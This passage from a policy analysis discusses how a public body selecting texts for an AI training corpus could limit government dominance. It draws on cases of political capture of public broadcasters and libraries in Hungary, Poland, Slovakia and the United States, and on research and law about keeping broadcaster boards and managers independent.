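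People acting in good faith may also be unsure which side a document represents. Council minutes are government documents that contain opposition speeches. A backbencher from the governing party may oppose the law, and a newspaper article may quote all sides without supporting any. A language model could sort documents by the opinions in them, but its own biases would then affect the weights.

The French court avoids classifying people by opinion. A body selecting documents for a corpus could do the same by sorting them by who published them and in what office, which anyone can check. It then wouldn't have to decide whether a tenants' group is left-wing. A ministry's press release would count as government material, and so would a paper from an institute whose director the minister can dismiss.

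A ceiling on the government's share needs even less sorting than a quota for every group, because the body only has to determine whether the state published a document. To limit the government to half of the text on the housing law, the body would give government documents a weight of 0.43 and everything else a weight of one. The opposition would then have 33 percent and others 17 percent. The ceiling addresses the main danger of a state-run corpus, but it wouldn't prevent bias among the other publishers, so the body would still need to look for lasting imbalances there.

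The ceiling may need an exception for factual claims. If the government's 7,000 documents include the only reliable figures on rents, reducing their weight would make the model less accurate about rents. The body could treat the statistics office's figures separately from the minister's speeches, if the office really is independent.

### Labels instead of weights

A selecting body could also label each document with its publisher, date and type, and let developers choose the weights instead of balancing the corpus itself. A developer building a chatbot for schools might want equal shares from each side, while a historian might want the government's documents in full. The state would then have no say in how much each side counts. Developers who disagreed about the weights could use the same corpus, which is hard once someone has deleted or duplicated documents to reach a target.

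Broadcasting offers a partial precedent. Ofcom's code requires a programme that presents a personal view to make this clear to the audience at the start. Ofcom calls this a minimum that may not always be sufficient, and other viewpoints must still appear in most such programmes or in linked ones. The broadcast audience hears the warning, whereas a pupil who asks the finished chatbot about the housing law never sees the labels that the developer saw in the corpus.

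Labels also leave the default in place. Unless a developer changes the weights, every document has a weight of one and the government has 70 percent of the text. Many developers, especially foreign ones, would probably keep the default.

A publisher's name can also hide where a text came from. Most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues traced was not on known government or news sites, so the body would have to search for copied passages and label those too.

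The most ambitious defence of a one-sided corpus is that developers will mix it with other text anyway. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, made a similar argument about its British channel, claiming that viewers already knew the dominant account from other media and turned to RT for the Russian perspective. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom refused to take this into account, because a broadcaster that leaves other views implicit doesn't give them due weight, and RT lost its appeal.

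The argument is somewhat stronger for a corpus than for a broadcaster, because developers add other text, whereas a viewer of RT may not watch anything else. But it holds only where developers have enough other text on the subject, and they may not have enough on a Norwegian or Taiwanese law.

The body could combine labels with a ceiling by releasing every admitted document with its labels and publishing default weights that keep the government below half of the text on each contested subject. Developers could change the weights, but one who kept the defaults would no longer give the government 70 percent. The body would still have to decide which subjects are contested, and a government that wanted to keep its share would start by arguing that the housing law isn't contested.

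## How governments have taken control of public broadcasters and libraries

Rules about balance depend on the people who apply them, and a government that dislikes the results can replace those people. In Hungary, Poland and Slovakia, newly elected governments passed laws that ended the terms of the people running public broadcasting. In the United States, the president dismissed officials without a new law. Courts sometimes objected, but usually long after the takeover.

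### How common capture is

State Media Monitor, which classes the *People's Daily* as captured, grades state and public media in about 170 countries. In its study *Independence Under Siege*, Dragomir and Jasin (2025) counted 512 of 606 outlets (85 percent) as captured or controlled. Only 19 met the strictest standard of independence. In Europe, 54 of 116 outlets were independent.

The project asks who pays for an outlet, who owns or manages it, and whether the authorities influence its editorial decisions. The answers determine the outlet's category:

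| Category | Meaning | Worldwide | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent public | Funding and governance both shield the outlet from the government | 19 | 13 |
| Independent, but state-funded, state-managed or both | Editors decide, though the state has a way to put pressure on them | 75 | 41 |
| Captured public | Authorities use their hold on management to shape content | 67 | 8 |
| Captured private | A private owner depends on government contracts or advertising | 53 | 23 |
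| State-controlled | The government dominates funding, management and content | 392 | 31 |

The project can usually answer the first two questions from laws and accounts, but editorial control is harder to establish. Some outlets are propaganda organs by statute. For the rest, the project relies on press coverage, academic studies and interviews with local experts and journalists. It conducted 363 interviews for this edition but analysed samples of content only in selected countries, so its grades are mostly informed opinions about editorial control.

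The worldwide figure is a poor forecast for a country like Norway. Nearly half of the outlets are in sub-Saharan Africa, Eurasia, or the Middle East and North Africa, where only 7 of 290 are independent. Many of those 290 have never been independent, so they can't be used to estimate how often governments take control of an independent body.

The European figure also needs adjusting because it includes 23 private companies. Without them, 54 of 93 outlets, or 58 percent, are independent. Captured outlets are also clustered. Eight of Europe's 31 state-controlled outlets are Spanish regional broadcasters, and only one of Spain's was in that category in 2022. An established democracy can evidently lose several independent regional broadcasters within three years.

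The rate at which independent outlets lose their status would be a better guide. Dragomir and Jasin report six such losses, against 96 independent outlets in 2024. At that rate, one in sixteen a year, nearly half of independent outlets would lose their status at least once in a decade. But the rate is very uncertain, because the study also names eight outlets that became independent while the total fell by two, which implies about ten departures rather than six.

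One of those departures was a mistake. PBS, the American public television network, kept operating, but the study said that Congress had effectively suspended its operations and put its workforce on indefinite leave. The body that closed was the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which had passed federal money to PBS and others until Congress withdrew $1.1 billion through the Rescissions Act of 2025. The project corrected the error in a June 2026 update to State Media Monitor's *Public Broadcasting Service (PBS)* (2025), and State Media Monitor's *United States of America (USA)* (2026) grades PBS as independent again. One outlet barely changes the worldwide share, but a single grade is worth checking before relying on it.

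State Media Monitor's *Global Study* (2026) classifies 493 of 588 outlets (83.8 percent) as captured or controlled and 95 as independent. The slight improvement on earlier years may not be real, because the project has consolidated its database and recalculated the earlier figures.

### Hungary: six months in 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in spring 2010, enough to amend the constitution. On 6 July it passed an amendment that included new governing bodies for public media. *A Wave of Media Legislation* (Lengyel, 2010) describes the act that followed on 10 August, which merged the foundations that had governed each broadcaster into one. The prime minister would appoint the head of a new media authority for nine years, and that person would nominate the broadcasters' chief executives.

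The act also removed almost everyone on the old regulatory and supervisory bodies. The two regulators had already stopped functioning because nobody had replaced members who left. A government can disable a board this way before replacing it.

Hungary's parliament passed another media law on 21 December 2010. The opposition and civil society groups had no part in the debate, according to *Attacks on the Press in 2011* (2012), a review by the Committee to Protect Journalists, an American press-freedom organisation. Scoop's *European Principles Violated by Hungary Public Broadcasters* reports that on 1 January 2011 the three broadcasters and the national news agency, MTI, transferred their assets and most of their staff to a single fund. Human Rights Watch counts more than 1,600 dismissals in several waves and says the replacements followed the government's line.

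The main safeguard on paper was that members of the Media Council, the new regulator, needed a two-thirds vote in parliament. They served nine-year terms. A two-thirds requirement normally forces parties to agree on candidates, but Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats by itself. The rule therefore let it choose every member and then protected its choices from the next government.

Resistance from outside achieved little and did not change who chose the broadcasters' managers. The Constitutional Court struck down a provision that would have ended the protection of journalists' confidential sources. The European Commission obtained changes that CPJ calls nominal, such as exempting bloggers from a duty to provide balanced coverage.

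In 2015 the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers at the Council of Europe, explained that a ruling party that controls money and staff can interfere without issuing formal orders or sanctions, which leaves courts with nothing to review. Courts would face the same problem with a training corpus if a minister appointed the people who select its contents but never sent them orders about what to include or exclude.

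MTI was also the only authorised supplier of news to public media. This rule was due for repeal in July 2015, according to Ó Fathaigh (2015), in *European Commission for Democracy through Law*. Waight and colleagues expect state media to influence language models most when there is plenty of uniform text in a language spoken mainly in one country. Hungarian public media therefore come close to meeting these conditions.

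Much of the evidence about daily practice came from staff. State Media Monitor's *Hungarian Radio and Television* (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes a 482-page record that MTI journalists compiled from emails, chats and other correspondence going back to 2015. They sorted the cases by whether managers had commissioned or suppressed the news, discarded it, manipulated it, or censored and falsified it. A training corpus built from MTI's published reports would include the manipulated stories but not the discarded ones.

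### Hungary after the 2026 election

In the first eleven days of April 2026, MTI mentioned Orbán in 354 reports and his challenger, Péter Magyar, in 36. These counts don't measure whether the coverage was favourable. On 12 April Magyar's party, Tisza, won 141 of 199 seats, which gave it a two-thirds majority too.

Tisza used much the same method as Fidesz. On 23 June, six weeks after the new government took office, parliament passed a law that abolished the old foundation and created an Independent Public Media Board. The law also ended the terms of the Media Council and the broadcasting executives (Sorbán, *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting*, 2026), effective four days after the vote. In *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026), CPJ welcomes the direction but notes that the government held no meaningful public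 consultation beforehand. According to DW, Orbán called the overhaul "a new step in the Tisza Party's tyranny".

The new rules are better than the old ones. The governing parties, the opposition and media organisations each nominate three of the board's nine members, and the board may not decide what goes into programmes. But the quota gives the opposition little protection, because the majority in parliament can reject its candidates. Parliament has to elect every member by a two-thirds majority, and the opposition's three nominees didn't get through the committee stage. The board started work in September with the other six members.

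The interim managers took the main television channel's news off the air on 7 July and apologised on screen for years of untruths. Bulletins returned after 44 days. In early August the managers announced two newsroom appointments. Magyar commented on Facebook, roughly, "I don't think so…", and the managers withdrew both the next day. Nobody has found a formal instruction. The episode fits the Venice Commission's description of influence without a traceable order, even though this government says it wants independent media.

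On 21 November the board chose Attila Kert as permanent chief executive after hearing 14 applicants. The vote was six to one, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Attila Kert Elected to Lead Hungary’s Public Broadcaster* (2026). Kert had run the Hungarian office of the news channel Euronews, and Euronews (2026) reports that he promises to restore the broadcaster's credibility. In October, State Media Monitor had still graded the broadcaster as state-controlled, but only provisionally, because nobody had yet assessed its new output systematically.

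### Poland: a quick takeover and a disputed rescue

Poland's Law and Justice party used an ordinary law to take control of the public broadcasters after coming to power in November 2015 without enough votes to amend the constitution. The constitution makes a National Broadcasting Council responsible for protecting the public interest in broadcasting, and the council had a central role in choosing the broadcasters' managers. On 30 December the lower house voted to end those managers' terms and let the treasury minister name new ones. The president signed the law on 7 January 2016. The next day the minister put Jacek Kurski, a former member of parliament for the party, in charge of the television broadcaster TVP.

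In mid-2016 the government moved the power of appointment to a new National Media Council, where the party had a majority. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that excluding the older council from appointments had been unconstitutional. By then Kurski had run TVP for eleven months, and the new council kept its power.

A coalition led by Donald Tusk took office on 13 December 2023. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto a repeal of the law, so the culture minister used company law instead. On 19 December he exercised the state's powers as sole shareholder in TVP, Polish Radio and the Polish Press Agency to dismiss their boards. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day, while Law and Justice politicians occupied its building.

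Duda vetoed funding for public media a few days later, and the minister responded by putting all three companies into liquidation. They kept broadcasting under liquidators he appointed. The government ignored objections from the Constitutional Tribunal, whose judges Law and Justice had chosen. Courts that keep the company register disagreed about whether to record the changes. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had often criticised the previous government, also doubted the legal basis.

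Dragomir and Jasin upgraded all three organisations to independent categories in 2025, though they warn that years of political appointments will make recovery hard. The organisations' output may well have improved, but a future minister who disliked TVP could cite Tusk's government as a precedent for dismissing its board without a new law.

### Slovakia: a new broadcaster in eleven days

Robert Fico's government, in office in Slovakia since October 2023, accused the public broadcaster, RTVS, of bias. Dismissing its director-general before the end of the term in 2027 would have required legal grounds, so the government abolished RTVS. Parliament voted on 20 June 2024 to replace it with a new broadcaster, STVR. The change took effect on 1 July and ended the director-general's term.

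STVR took over the channels, buildings and staff. Its council has nine members, four named by the culture minister and five elected by parliament, so a government with a parliamentary majority can fill all nine seats. Thousands of people had demonstrated against the plan, staff protested on air, and opposition members left the chamber before the vote, but none of this delayed the law.

Dragomir and Jasin classed STVR, Slovakia's public broadcaster, as state-controlled in both 2024 and 2025, and say it is increasingly a propaganda channel. Czech Television has kept its classification as independent despite years of political attacks. Its critics had not yet managed to change the law that governs it.

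### Voice of America: court victories without broadcasts

Voice of America (VOA), which broadcasts to foreign audiences, had more legal protection than most European broadcasters. It belongs to the US Agency for Global Media, whose chief executive needs the Senate's approval. A statute requires the chief executive and the secretary of state to respect the broadcasters' professional independence. An advisory board must approve the appointment or removal of the head of any network. President Trump dismissed the board's members after returning to office, so the requirement for its approval offered little protection.

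On 14 March 2025 an executive order required the agency to shrink to the minimum set by law. VOA put its more than 1,300 employees on leave that month, according to Poynter's *Government-Funded Media*. Kari Lake, a Republican politician, ran the agency as acting chief executive without a Senate vote.

State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the rulings that followed. On 7 March 2026 Judge Royce Lamberth found that Lake had served unlawfully and voided her actions as acting chief. MediaPost (2026) reports that these included more than 1,000 layoffs. On 17 March he set aside the measures that had shrunk the agency and ordered the staff back to work. An appeals court suspended the return-to-work order two weeks later.

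These rulings came about a year after the executive order, and they didn't bring the old service back. In October 2026 VOA was broadcasting in eight languages, none of them English, compared with 49 before March 2025. Congress also resisted, providing $652.7 million when the administration had asked for $153 million to close the agency down. But the funding didn't force managers to broadcast, and in July the agency was spending an estimated $1.6 million a week on 420 employees who were on leave.

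The takeover affected content as well as capacity. NPR, the public radio network, reported in January 2026 that the executive overseeing VOA's Persian service had urged editors not to book guests who might criticise Trump. Four VOA journalists have since sued, alleging that management made them publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. A record of the guests editors turned down would have made these allegations easier to settle.

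The agency also funds broadcasters that are separate nonprofit companies, and that status protected them unevenly. A separate company can keep its own managers but still run out of money. Alhurra, an Arabic television channel run by one of these companies, ended its broadcasts in April 2025. Radio Free Asia, another of the companies, said in February 2026 that it had resumed its Mandarin, Tibetan and Uyghur services.

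### The Librarian of Congress

On 8 May 2025 the White House dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, with a single email. The Senate had approved her appointment, and her ten-year term ran until September 2026. The law sets the length of the term and requires the Senate to approve an appointment, but it doesn't list grounds for removal. The library's detailed collection policies couldn't protect her because they cover only what the staff acquire.

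A White House spokeswoman said Carla Hayden was dismissed as Librarian of Congress because of her diversity policies and because she had put unsuitable books in the library for children. The Library of Congress is a research library whose readers must be at least 16, but a collection as large as its own will always contain something a politician can object to.

Two days later the White House also dismissed Shira Perlmutter, head of the library's Copyright Office. Her office had just released a draft report concluding that copyright law doesn't permit every use of protected works to train AI. The timing doesn't prove that the report led to her dismissal.

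Trump named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting librarian. Before any court acted, the library's staff refused to accept the appointment, and Hayden's deputy, Robert Newlen, kept running the library.

Hayden didn't sue, but Perlmutter did, arguing that only a lawfully appointed librarian could dismiss her and that the president had no power to install Blanche. A district judge refused to reinstate her in July 2025. In September an appeals court voted two to one to let her return to work while the case continued. In January 2026 the Supreme Court postponed its decision until it had ruled in two other cases about the president's power to dismiss officials. Much of the argument is about whether the library belongs to Congress or to the executive, which mattered little while presidents left the librarian alone.

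### Recoveries in South Korea, Japan and Indonesia

Dragomir and Jasin also record public broadcasters in Asia that regained their independence. South Korea's KBS was downgraded in 2024, after the government put pressure on its finances and KBS, under its own politically appointed president, cancelled a major current affairs programme. Lee Jae-myung won the national presidential election in 2025, and in August parliament changed the broadcasting law to give the public more say, and politicians less, in choosing KBS's leaders. The study, published two months later, moved KBS straight to the highest category.

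The project kept Hungary's broadcaster in the lowest category in 2026 because a new law doesn't show how editors behave. By the same standard, its upgrade of KBS looks premature.

Japan's NHK recovered without a comparable change in the law. The researchers reclassified it from captured to independent because they found no documented case of direct government intervention since 2024. They add that board appointments still leave NHK open to political pressure and that its journalists may censor themselves. The lack of documented cases is fairly weak evidence of independence, since the Hungarian cases came to light largely through leaked emails and a change of government.

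Indonesia's television and radio broadcasters, TVRI and RRI, went from state-controlled to independent. The study attributes this to experienced media professionals on their boards, journalists who aired sensitive debates, and joint work against hoaxes during the 2024 election. Neither broadcaster has an independent commission to protect it, so a government could probably undo the change by appointing different people.

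### The methods that recur

Governments have used a small number of methods, and each has a counterpart at a body that selects texts for a corpus:

| Method | Where governments used it | What it would look like at a selecting body |
|---|---|---|
| New governing body | Hungary in 2010 and 2026, Poland in 2016, Slovakia | A law replaces the selection board and ends its members' terms |
| Mass dismissal | Hungary, Voice of America | The curators who know why each source is in the corpus all leave at once |
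| Merger or refounding | Hungary, Slovakia, Nepal | A ministry moves the library's corpus team into a new AI agency |
| Acting head | US Agency for Global Media, Library of Congress | An official who never went through the appointment procedure approves the next release |
| Audit | Israel | A government committee examines the cost of an unwelcome tranche |
| Budget | Taiwan, Voice of America | Money for newspaper licences ends, while government documents stay free |

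A merger that gives a government more control over a broadcaster can look routine. In September 2024 Nepal passed a bill to merge its state television and radio as an efficiency measure, and placed the new organisation directly under the communications ministry. Audits are even harder to oppose, because anyone who spends public money should expect them. In March 2024 Israel's parliament empowered a government-appointed committee to examine the public broadcaster's accounts and barred the broadcaster from making films and documentaries. Dragomir and Jasin see this as pressure on its journalists, though they still class the broadcaster as independent.

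Opposition parties can also cut budgets. Taiwan's legislature, where the opposition had a majority, cut public television's budget by 25 percent in March 2025. Even a cut with no political purpose could bias the corpus if it affected the body that selects the texts. If Norway's library could no longer afford its newspaper licence, it would lose the text most likely to criticise ministers.

The takeovers by legislation took less than two weeks. In Hungary in 2026, the old terms ended four days after parliament's vote. Poland had a new head of television nine days after the vote, and Slovakia had a new broadcaster after eleven. The Polish tribunal and the American judge took about a year to rule. A body that selects and publishes a new corpus every year could therefore release one edition under its new managers before any court had ruled.

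When a government takes control of a broadcaster, new bulletins replace the old ones, but people who have downloaded an openly published corpus keep their copies. If a new government had the Dutch corpus rebuilt, developers could keep using the old release, and researchers could compare the two to see which texts had disappeared. Nobody outside the library has a copy of Norway's newspaper corpus unless the library has let universities train on it, so changes to it could go unnoticed for years.

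## Appointing, dismissing and paying the selectors

Public broadcasters tend to be more independent where the law gives their managers long terms, makes those managers hard to dismiss and funds the broadcasters outside the annual budget. But such laws explain only part of the difference in independence between countries, and a parliamentary majority can rewrite them within days, as happened in Poland and Slovakia. The designers of a selecting body should assume that some future government will look for gaps in its statute.

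### Legal protection and independence in practice

*The Political Independence of Public Service Broadcasters* (Hanretty, 2009) compares the legal protection of 36 public broadcasters in democracies with their independence in practice, to find out which safeguards work. Italy's and France's each appear twice because a new law had changed their protection. The study defines a broadcaster as independent if its staff decide what to broadcast without acting on politicians' instructions, threats or inducements, or in anticipation of them.

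Nobody can observe that for hundreds of journalists, so Hanretty borrowed a method that economists use for central banks and looked at how often the chief executive changes:

independence = 1 − (turnover + vulnerability) / 2

Turnover is one divided by the average number of years a chief executive stays. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of chief executive within six months. If a broadcaster's chief executives stay five years on average, and three in ten changes of government bring a new one within six months, its turnover is 0.2, its vulnerability is 0.3 and it scores 0.75. The actual scores cover 266 chief executives and range from 0.27 for Bulgarian television to 0.96 for the Swiss broadcaster. The BBC scored 0.89 and Hungarian television 0.36.

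Hanretty measured legal protection with thirteen questions about each broadcaster's statute, which also give a score between zero and one. These are the main ones:

| Question | Most protection | Least protection |
|---|---|---|
| How long do managers and board members serve? | More than six years | No fixed term |
| Who appoints the managers? | The board or another independent body | One or two ministers |
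| Can anyone dismiss them early? | No | Yes, whenever the appointing body likes |
| How does the money arrive? | A licence fee that rises automatically | An annual grant from parliament |
| Who approves borrowing and new services? | The broadcaster | A minister |
| How often must it report to politicians? | Never | In person, more than once a year |

He also expected the size of the market for news to matter. Where many people buy newspapers, journalism becomes a full-time profession with its own associations and standards. News agencies also develop a neutral style, because they sell the same report to papers with different politics. Hanretty measured the market by daily newspaper circulation per 1,000 people in 1975 and arrived at this formula:

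predicted independence = −0.126 + 0.411 × legal protection + 0.125 × ln(newspaper circulation)

The formula applies a deduction to formerly communist countries because their governments had inflated newspaper circulation. It accounts for 54 percent of the variation in independence. *Public service broadcasting's continued rude health* (Hanretty, 2012) adds that the news market explains about twice as much as the law.

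Going from the weakest legal protection in the sample (0.15) to the strongest (0.82) raises predicted independence by 0.28, which is the gap between Norway's broadcaster and Romania's. Doubling newspaper circulation adds about 0.09.

Two rival explanations lacked statistically significant support. One was that countries with a partisan civil service also get partisan broadcasters, and the other was that broadcasters lose their independence where the parties are far apart. *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2009), a journal article on the same subject, also tested whether politicians leave a broadcaster alone if it has a large audience, and found no significant effect.

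However, the evidence that the law matters is less solid. When Hanretty kept the rival explanations in the formula, the estimated effect of legal protection fell from 0.41 to 0.32. If the law made no difference, an estimate that large would turn up by chance about 9 times in 100, which is above the usual cutoff of 5 in 100. The 36 cases are also too few to rule out some harm from a partisan civil service.

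The turnover of chief executives can also be a misleading measure of independence, since a manager may keep the job by obeying politicians. The score for Italy's broadcaster, Rai, fell from 0.81 to 0.42 after a reform in 1993, yet Hanretty concludes in his own history of Rai that it became more independent, because the parties lost much of their influence over hiring. Protective laws may also not be what keeps a broadcaster safe, since a government that tolerates criticism is probably more willing to pass them and might have left the broadcaster alone anyway.

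The index also has no question about how easily parliament can change the statute. Poland's TVP scored 0.75 for independence in 2009, the same as the American Corporation for Public Broadcasting, but in both cases a simple vote of the legislature was later enough to overcome the legal protection. Such protection seems to work mainly against governments that want influence but don't want to be seen passing a law to get it.

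### Why a profession's own rules help

In Hanretty's explanation for the effect of the news market, ministers who dislike a programme will try to change the staff if they think its journalists slant the news and others would slant it their way. If written rules determine how journalists handle a story, new staff would produce much the same programme, so ministers gain little by replacing people. Such rules typically require journalists to find two sources for a claim and to ask everyone involved in a dispute for comment.

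Rules also let managers answer a minister's complaint by showing that the programme followed the rules. The minister then has no good reply. Repeating the complaint more loudly looks like a threat, insisting that the journalists misapplied a rule means arguing with the people who know it best, and attacking the rule looks hypocritical if it helped the minister's party six months earlier. When Irish politicians protested that the broadcaster RTÉ had broken an agreement with the parties by inviting the head of the National Farmers' Association, RTÉ pointed out that the agreement covered only politicians.

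If the programme was at fault, managers can blame a gap in the rules and close it. The BBC did something like this when it revised its guidelines on violence after the home secretary, Jim Callaghan, criticised it in the press.

Denmark's broadcaster, DR, had less developed rules. In 2003 the culture minister wrote to DR's chairman that the cabinet had discussed the broadcaster's "extremely one-sided" coverage of the Iraq war, and that many on the government's side wanted to privatise DR. The board dismissed the director-general the following year, officially over the cost of a new headquarters. Many commentators suspected the coverage was the reason, but nobody has proved it.

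Rules that politicians impose don't offer the same protection. People doing complicated work tend to follow outsiders' rules less closely than their own. A new government may also scrap the last one's rules, and journalists who obeyed them can then no longer cite them to defend their decisions. Managers also have to stay long enough to establish new rules. In the 1990s a Rai board nicknamed "the Professors" tried to introduce new rules for its journalists, but it was in office for only a year.

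The statistics make the evidence for this explanation look stronger than it is, because the formula includes newspaper circulation but not rules. In his histories of six broadcasters, Hanretty found several cases in which broadcasters used rules to fend off politicians, but only one that strongly supports the link to the wider profession. In that case, Swedish radio openly adopted the code of a journalists' association to forestall action in parliament.

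Librarians and archivists are the nearest equivalent to that profession for a corpus. If a minister demands to know why the corpus contains a pamphlet calling the government illegitimate, the head of the selecting body can answer that the national library has collected such pamphlets under the same rule for decades. That is a stronger answer than citing a rule the digital ministry wrote last year. Filters and sampling weights have no such tradition, but library associations could write standards for both now, before any particular government has a stake in the result.

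The selection rule also affects how much politicians gain by controlling appointments. Hanretty argues that they have more reason to fight over jobs under a promise of pluralism than under a promise of impartiality, because pluralism implies that the reporting depends on who does it, while impartiality implies that any competent journalist would report a story in roughly the same way. A rule that let each political camp choose its share of the texts would have the same drawback as pluralism. Sorting texts by publisher and office gives nearly the same result whoever does it, so a party gains less by replacing the staff.

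### Dividing the power to appoint

In Hanretty's data on the boards of six western European broadcasters, an average of 41 percent of members had a background in party politics where parliament made most of the appointments, compared with 32 percent where the government made most of them. These figures count against the assumption in his index that it is safer to let parliament appoint the board than to leave it to a minister. His statistical test exaggerates how certain the difference between the two averages is, because it counts each board again every year although most of the members stay the same.

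His explanation is that parties agree faster on a package in which each names its own people than on neutral candidates. A minister knows less about whom the other parties would accept as their own, so tends to choose people without a party. Packages can also paralyse a board. After Italy let a parliamentary committee appoint most of Rai's board in 1975, the board members split along party lines at their first meeting over how to run it, and the two Communists walked out.

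British Conservative governments appointed 22 politically active people to the BBC's board, of whom eight were Conservatives and eleven had been active for Labour. This restraint was a custom, and a new body in another country can't count on it, so the BBC's record isn't a good reason to let ministers choose the selectors.

Germany instead limits the state's share of the seats. In November 2009 the director of the national broadcaster ZDF couldn't reappoint its editor-in-chief, Nikolaus Brender, because the administrative council, where politicians held many of the seats, didn't agree. Doerr recounts in *The Federal Constitutional Court's ZDF Ruling and Its Consequences* that a Green member of parliament tried to have the Federal Constitutional Court review ZDF's rules but couldn't get the required quarter of her colleagues to support the application. The state governments of Rhineland-Palatinate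 and Hamburg then brought the case.

On 25 March 2014 the court ruled that people who belong to the state or are close to it may hold at most a third of the seats on each of ZDF's two boards. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that reports on media law, they held about 44 percent of one and 43 percent of the other, enough to block any decision that needed three-fifths of the votes if they voted together. People count toward the limit if they have the power to make political decisions for the state, so a deputy minister would count but a librarian on the state's payroll presumably wouldn't.

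The Federal Constitutional Court (2014) also barred the executive from having a controlling influence on who fills the remaining seats and required rules to keep people with conflicting state posts out of those seats. DW's *Court* (2014) reported that ZDF had until the end of June 2015 to comply. Observacom's *Public Media in Germany* adds that the larger board was to shrink from 77 to 60 members in January 2016.

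The court's condition about the remaining seats is as important as the limit, because the limit would achieve nothing if a minister could pick the people who fill those seats. On a board of 60, a state bloc of 20 needs only 11 of the other 40 members for a majority.

### A board with staggered terms

Many statutes stagger board members' terms so that no government can replace a whole board at once. Suppose a selecting body has a board of 15 whose members serve six-year terms, with five seats up for renewal every two years, and a new government takes office just after a renewal. The table shows how many seats the government's appointees hold if it fills all five vacancies each time, and how many they hold if other organisations fill some of them.

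| Years in office | Government fills all five | Government fills three of five | Government fills two of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

A government that fills every vacancy has ten seats within four years, or in about two if it takes office just before a renewal. Ten seats is exactly two-thirds of the total, so requiring a two-thirds vote to change the sampling weights wouldn't stop it. Unless somebody else controls some of the appointments, staggering only delays a takeover, and by less than one typical parliamentary term.

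If the government fills two of every five vacancies on a board of 15, it never holds more than six seats. Under the German limit the maximum would be five, so the government would have to fill two of the first five vacancies, two of the next five and one of the five after that.

Dividing the appointments fails if the government can veto the other organisations' nominees. Suppose it fills its two seats at each renewal and rejects everyone proposed for the other three. After two years the board has 12 members, two of them the government's. After four years it has nine, four of them the government's. After six years it has only the government's six appointees, although the statute gives the government only 40 percent of the seats. Hungary's new media board had a similar problem in 2026, when it began work without the three members the opposition was supposed to nominate. The other organisations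 should therefore appoint their members directly, without a vote in parliament.

### Librarians, interest groups or citizens drawn by lot

Librarians know how to apply a collection policy, and their profession has rules that predate the government in power. But many work for the state and hope for promotion there. They also tend to have similar educations, so a board of only librarians might not notice whose writing is missing.

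Interest groups can bring in people whom librarians overlook, and German broadcasting boards include many such groups. In Sweden, popular movements, industry and the press used to appoint some of the radio board's members. Olof Rydbeck, Swedish radio's former director-general, thought that members put the interests of whoever had appointed them before the broadcaster's. On a corpus board, a publishers' representative would have a financial interest in giving newspapers a high weight.

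Parliament also has to decide which groups get a seat, and some groups have ties to parties, such as Hanretty's examples of Catholic sports clubs and Communist trade unions. He also thinks groups may nominate more partisan people if they expect politicians on the same board to do so. People without an association, such as those who write mostly in online forums, get no seat.

A lottery among citizens prevents anyone from choosing the members, but a small board can still be unrepresentative by chance. If 40 percent of adults support the governing party, a random draw of 15 people gives its supporters a majority about one time in five. With 101 people, the chance falls to around 2 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a party's supporters don't always want what its ministers want. Still, a lottery suits a large panel that meets for a few important decisions better than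 a small board that has to understand technical subjects such as deduplication.

South Korea's reform of August 2025 combines several of these ideas. Parties in the National Assembly recommend 6 of the 15 board members of KBS, the public broadcaster. The others come from its viewers' committee, its staff, media scholars' associations and lawyers' groups. The parties' share is 40 percent, as in the last column of the table, so they need votes from other members for a majority. It's too early to know whether the other groups will act independently or side with the parties. A panel of at least 100 citizens proposes candidates for KBS's president.

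A selecting body could divide its seats in a similar way. Librarians and archivists would hold the largest share, universities and writers' associations would appoint others, and the government would have no more than a third. A citizens' panel could approve the head of selection and any large change in the weights. This would be slower than letting a ministry decide, and small countries may struggle to find enough qualified people who don't already work for one of the organisations involved.

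### Dismissal, and what European law requires

The head of selection probably matters more than any single board member. Hanretty's histories suggest that a strong, long-serving chief executive often did more for a broadcaster's independence than its board, because the chief executive could enforce the rules and argue with ministers. He recommends long terms and strict limits on dismissal for both chief executives and board members. For Rai's board, he suggests a seven-year term without reappointment, like that of Italy's competition authority, so that terms are less likely to coincide with the electoral cycle. Members who can't be reappointed also have no need to please a minister to get a second term.

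A fixed term gives selectors little protection if the law doesn't say when someone can end it early, as the dismissal of the Librarian of Congress showed. Irish law originally let the government dismiss members of RTÉ's governing authority at will. The government used that power in 1972, and parliament didn't restrict it until 1976.

Article 5 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), which has applied since August 2025, sets a minimum standard for public service media. Member states must ensure that these media are editorially and functionally independent, and procedures for appointing and dismissing their managers must "aim to guarantee" that independence. Managers must be appointed through open procedures, under criteria fixed in advance, and for terms long enough to make independence effective. They can be dismissed before their term ends only in exceptional cases,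 and they must be able to challenge the dismissal in court. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom at the European University Institute, notes that the final wording is much more precise than the European Commission's proposal.

Member states have been slow to apply the act. In 2025 most were still adapting their laws. Hungary, under Orbán, had asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the whole act. The case was still pending in January 2026, when the civil liberties group Liberties (2026) submitted its observations.

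Article 5 also makes it harder for governments to undo political capture. It allows early dismissal only in exceptional cases, which is hard to reconcile with Hungary's removal of Orbán-era executives in 2026. Protection against dismissal helps whoever holds the post, including people appointed for their loyalty. A country that writes such protection for a selecting body should therefore make the first appointments through the full open procedure. Otherwise, the law will protect the minister's first choices for years.

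The act covers media providers, so a library or institute that builds a corpus probably can't rely on it. A statute for a selecting body could copy the act's main points. It should also keep the head of selection in office until a court has ruled on the dismissal, except where there is evidence of a crime, because courts act much more slowly than governments.

### Money

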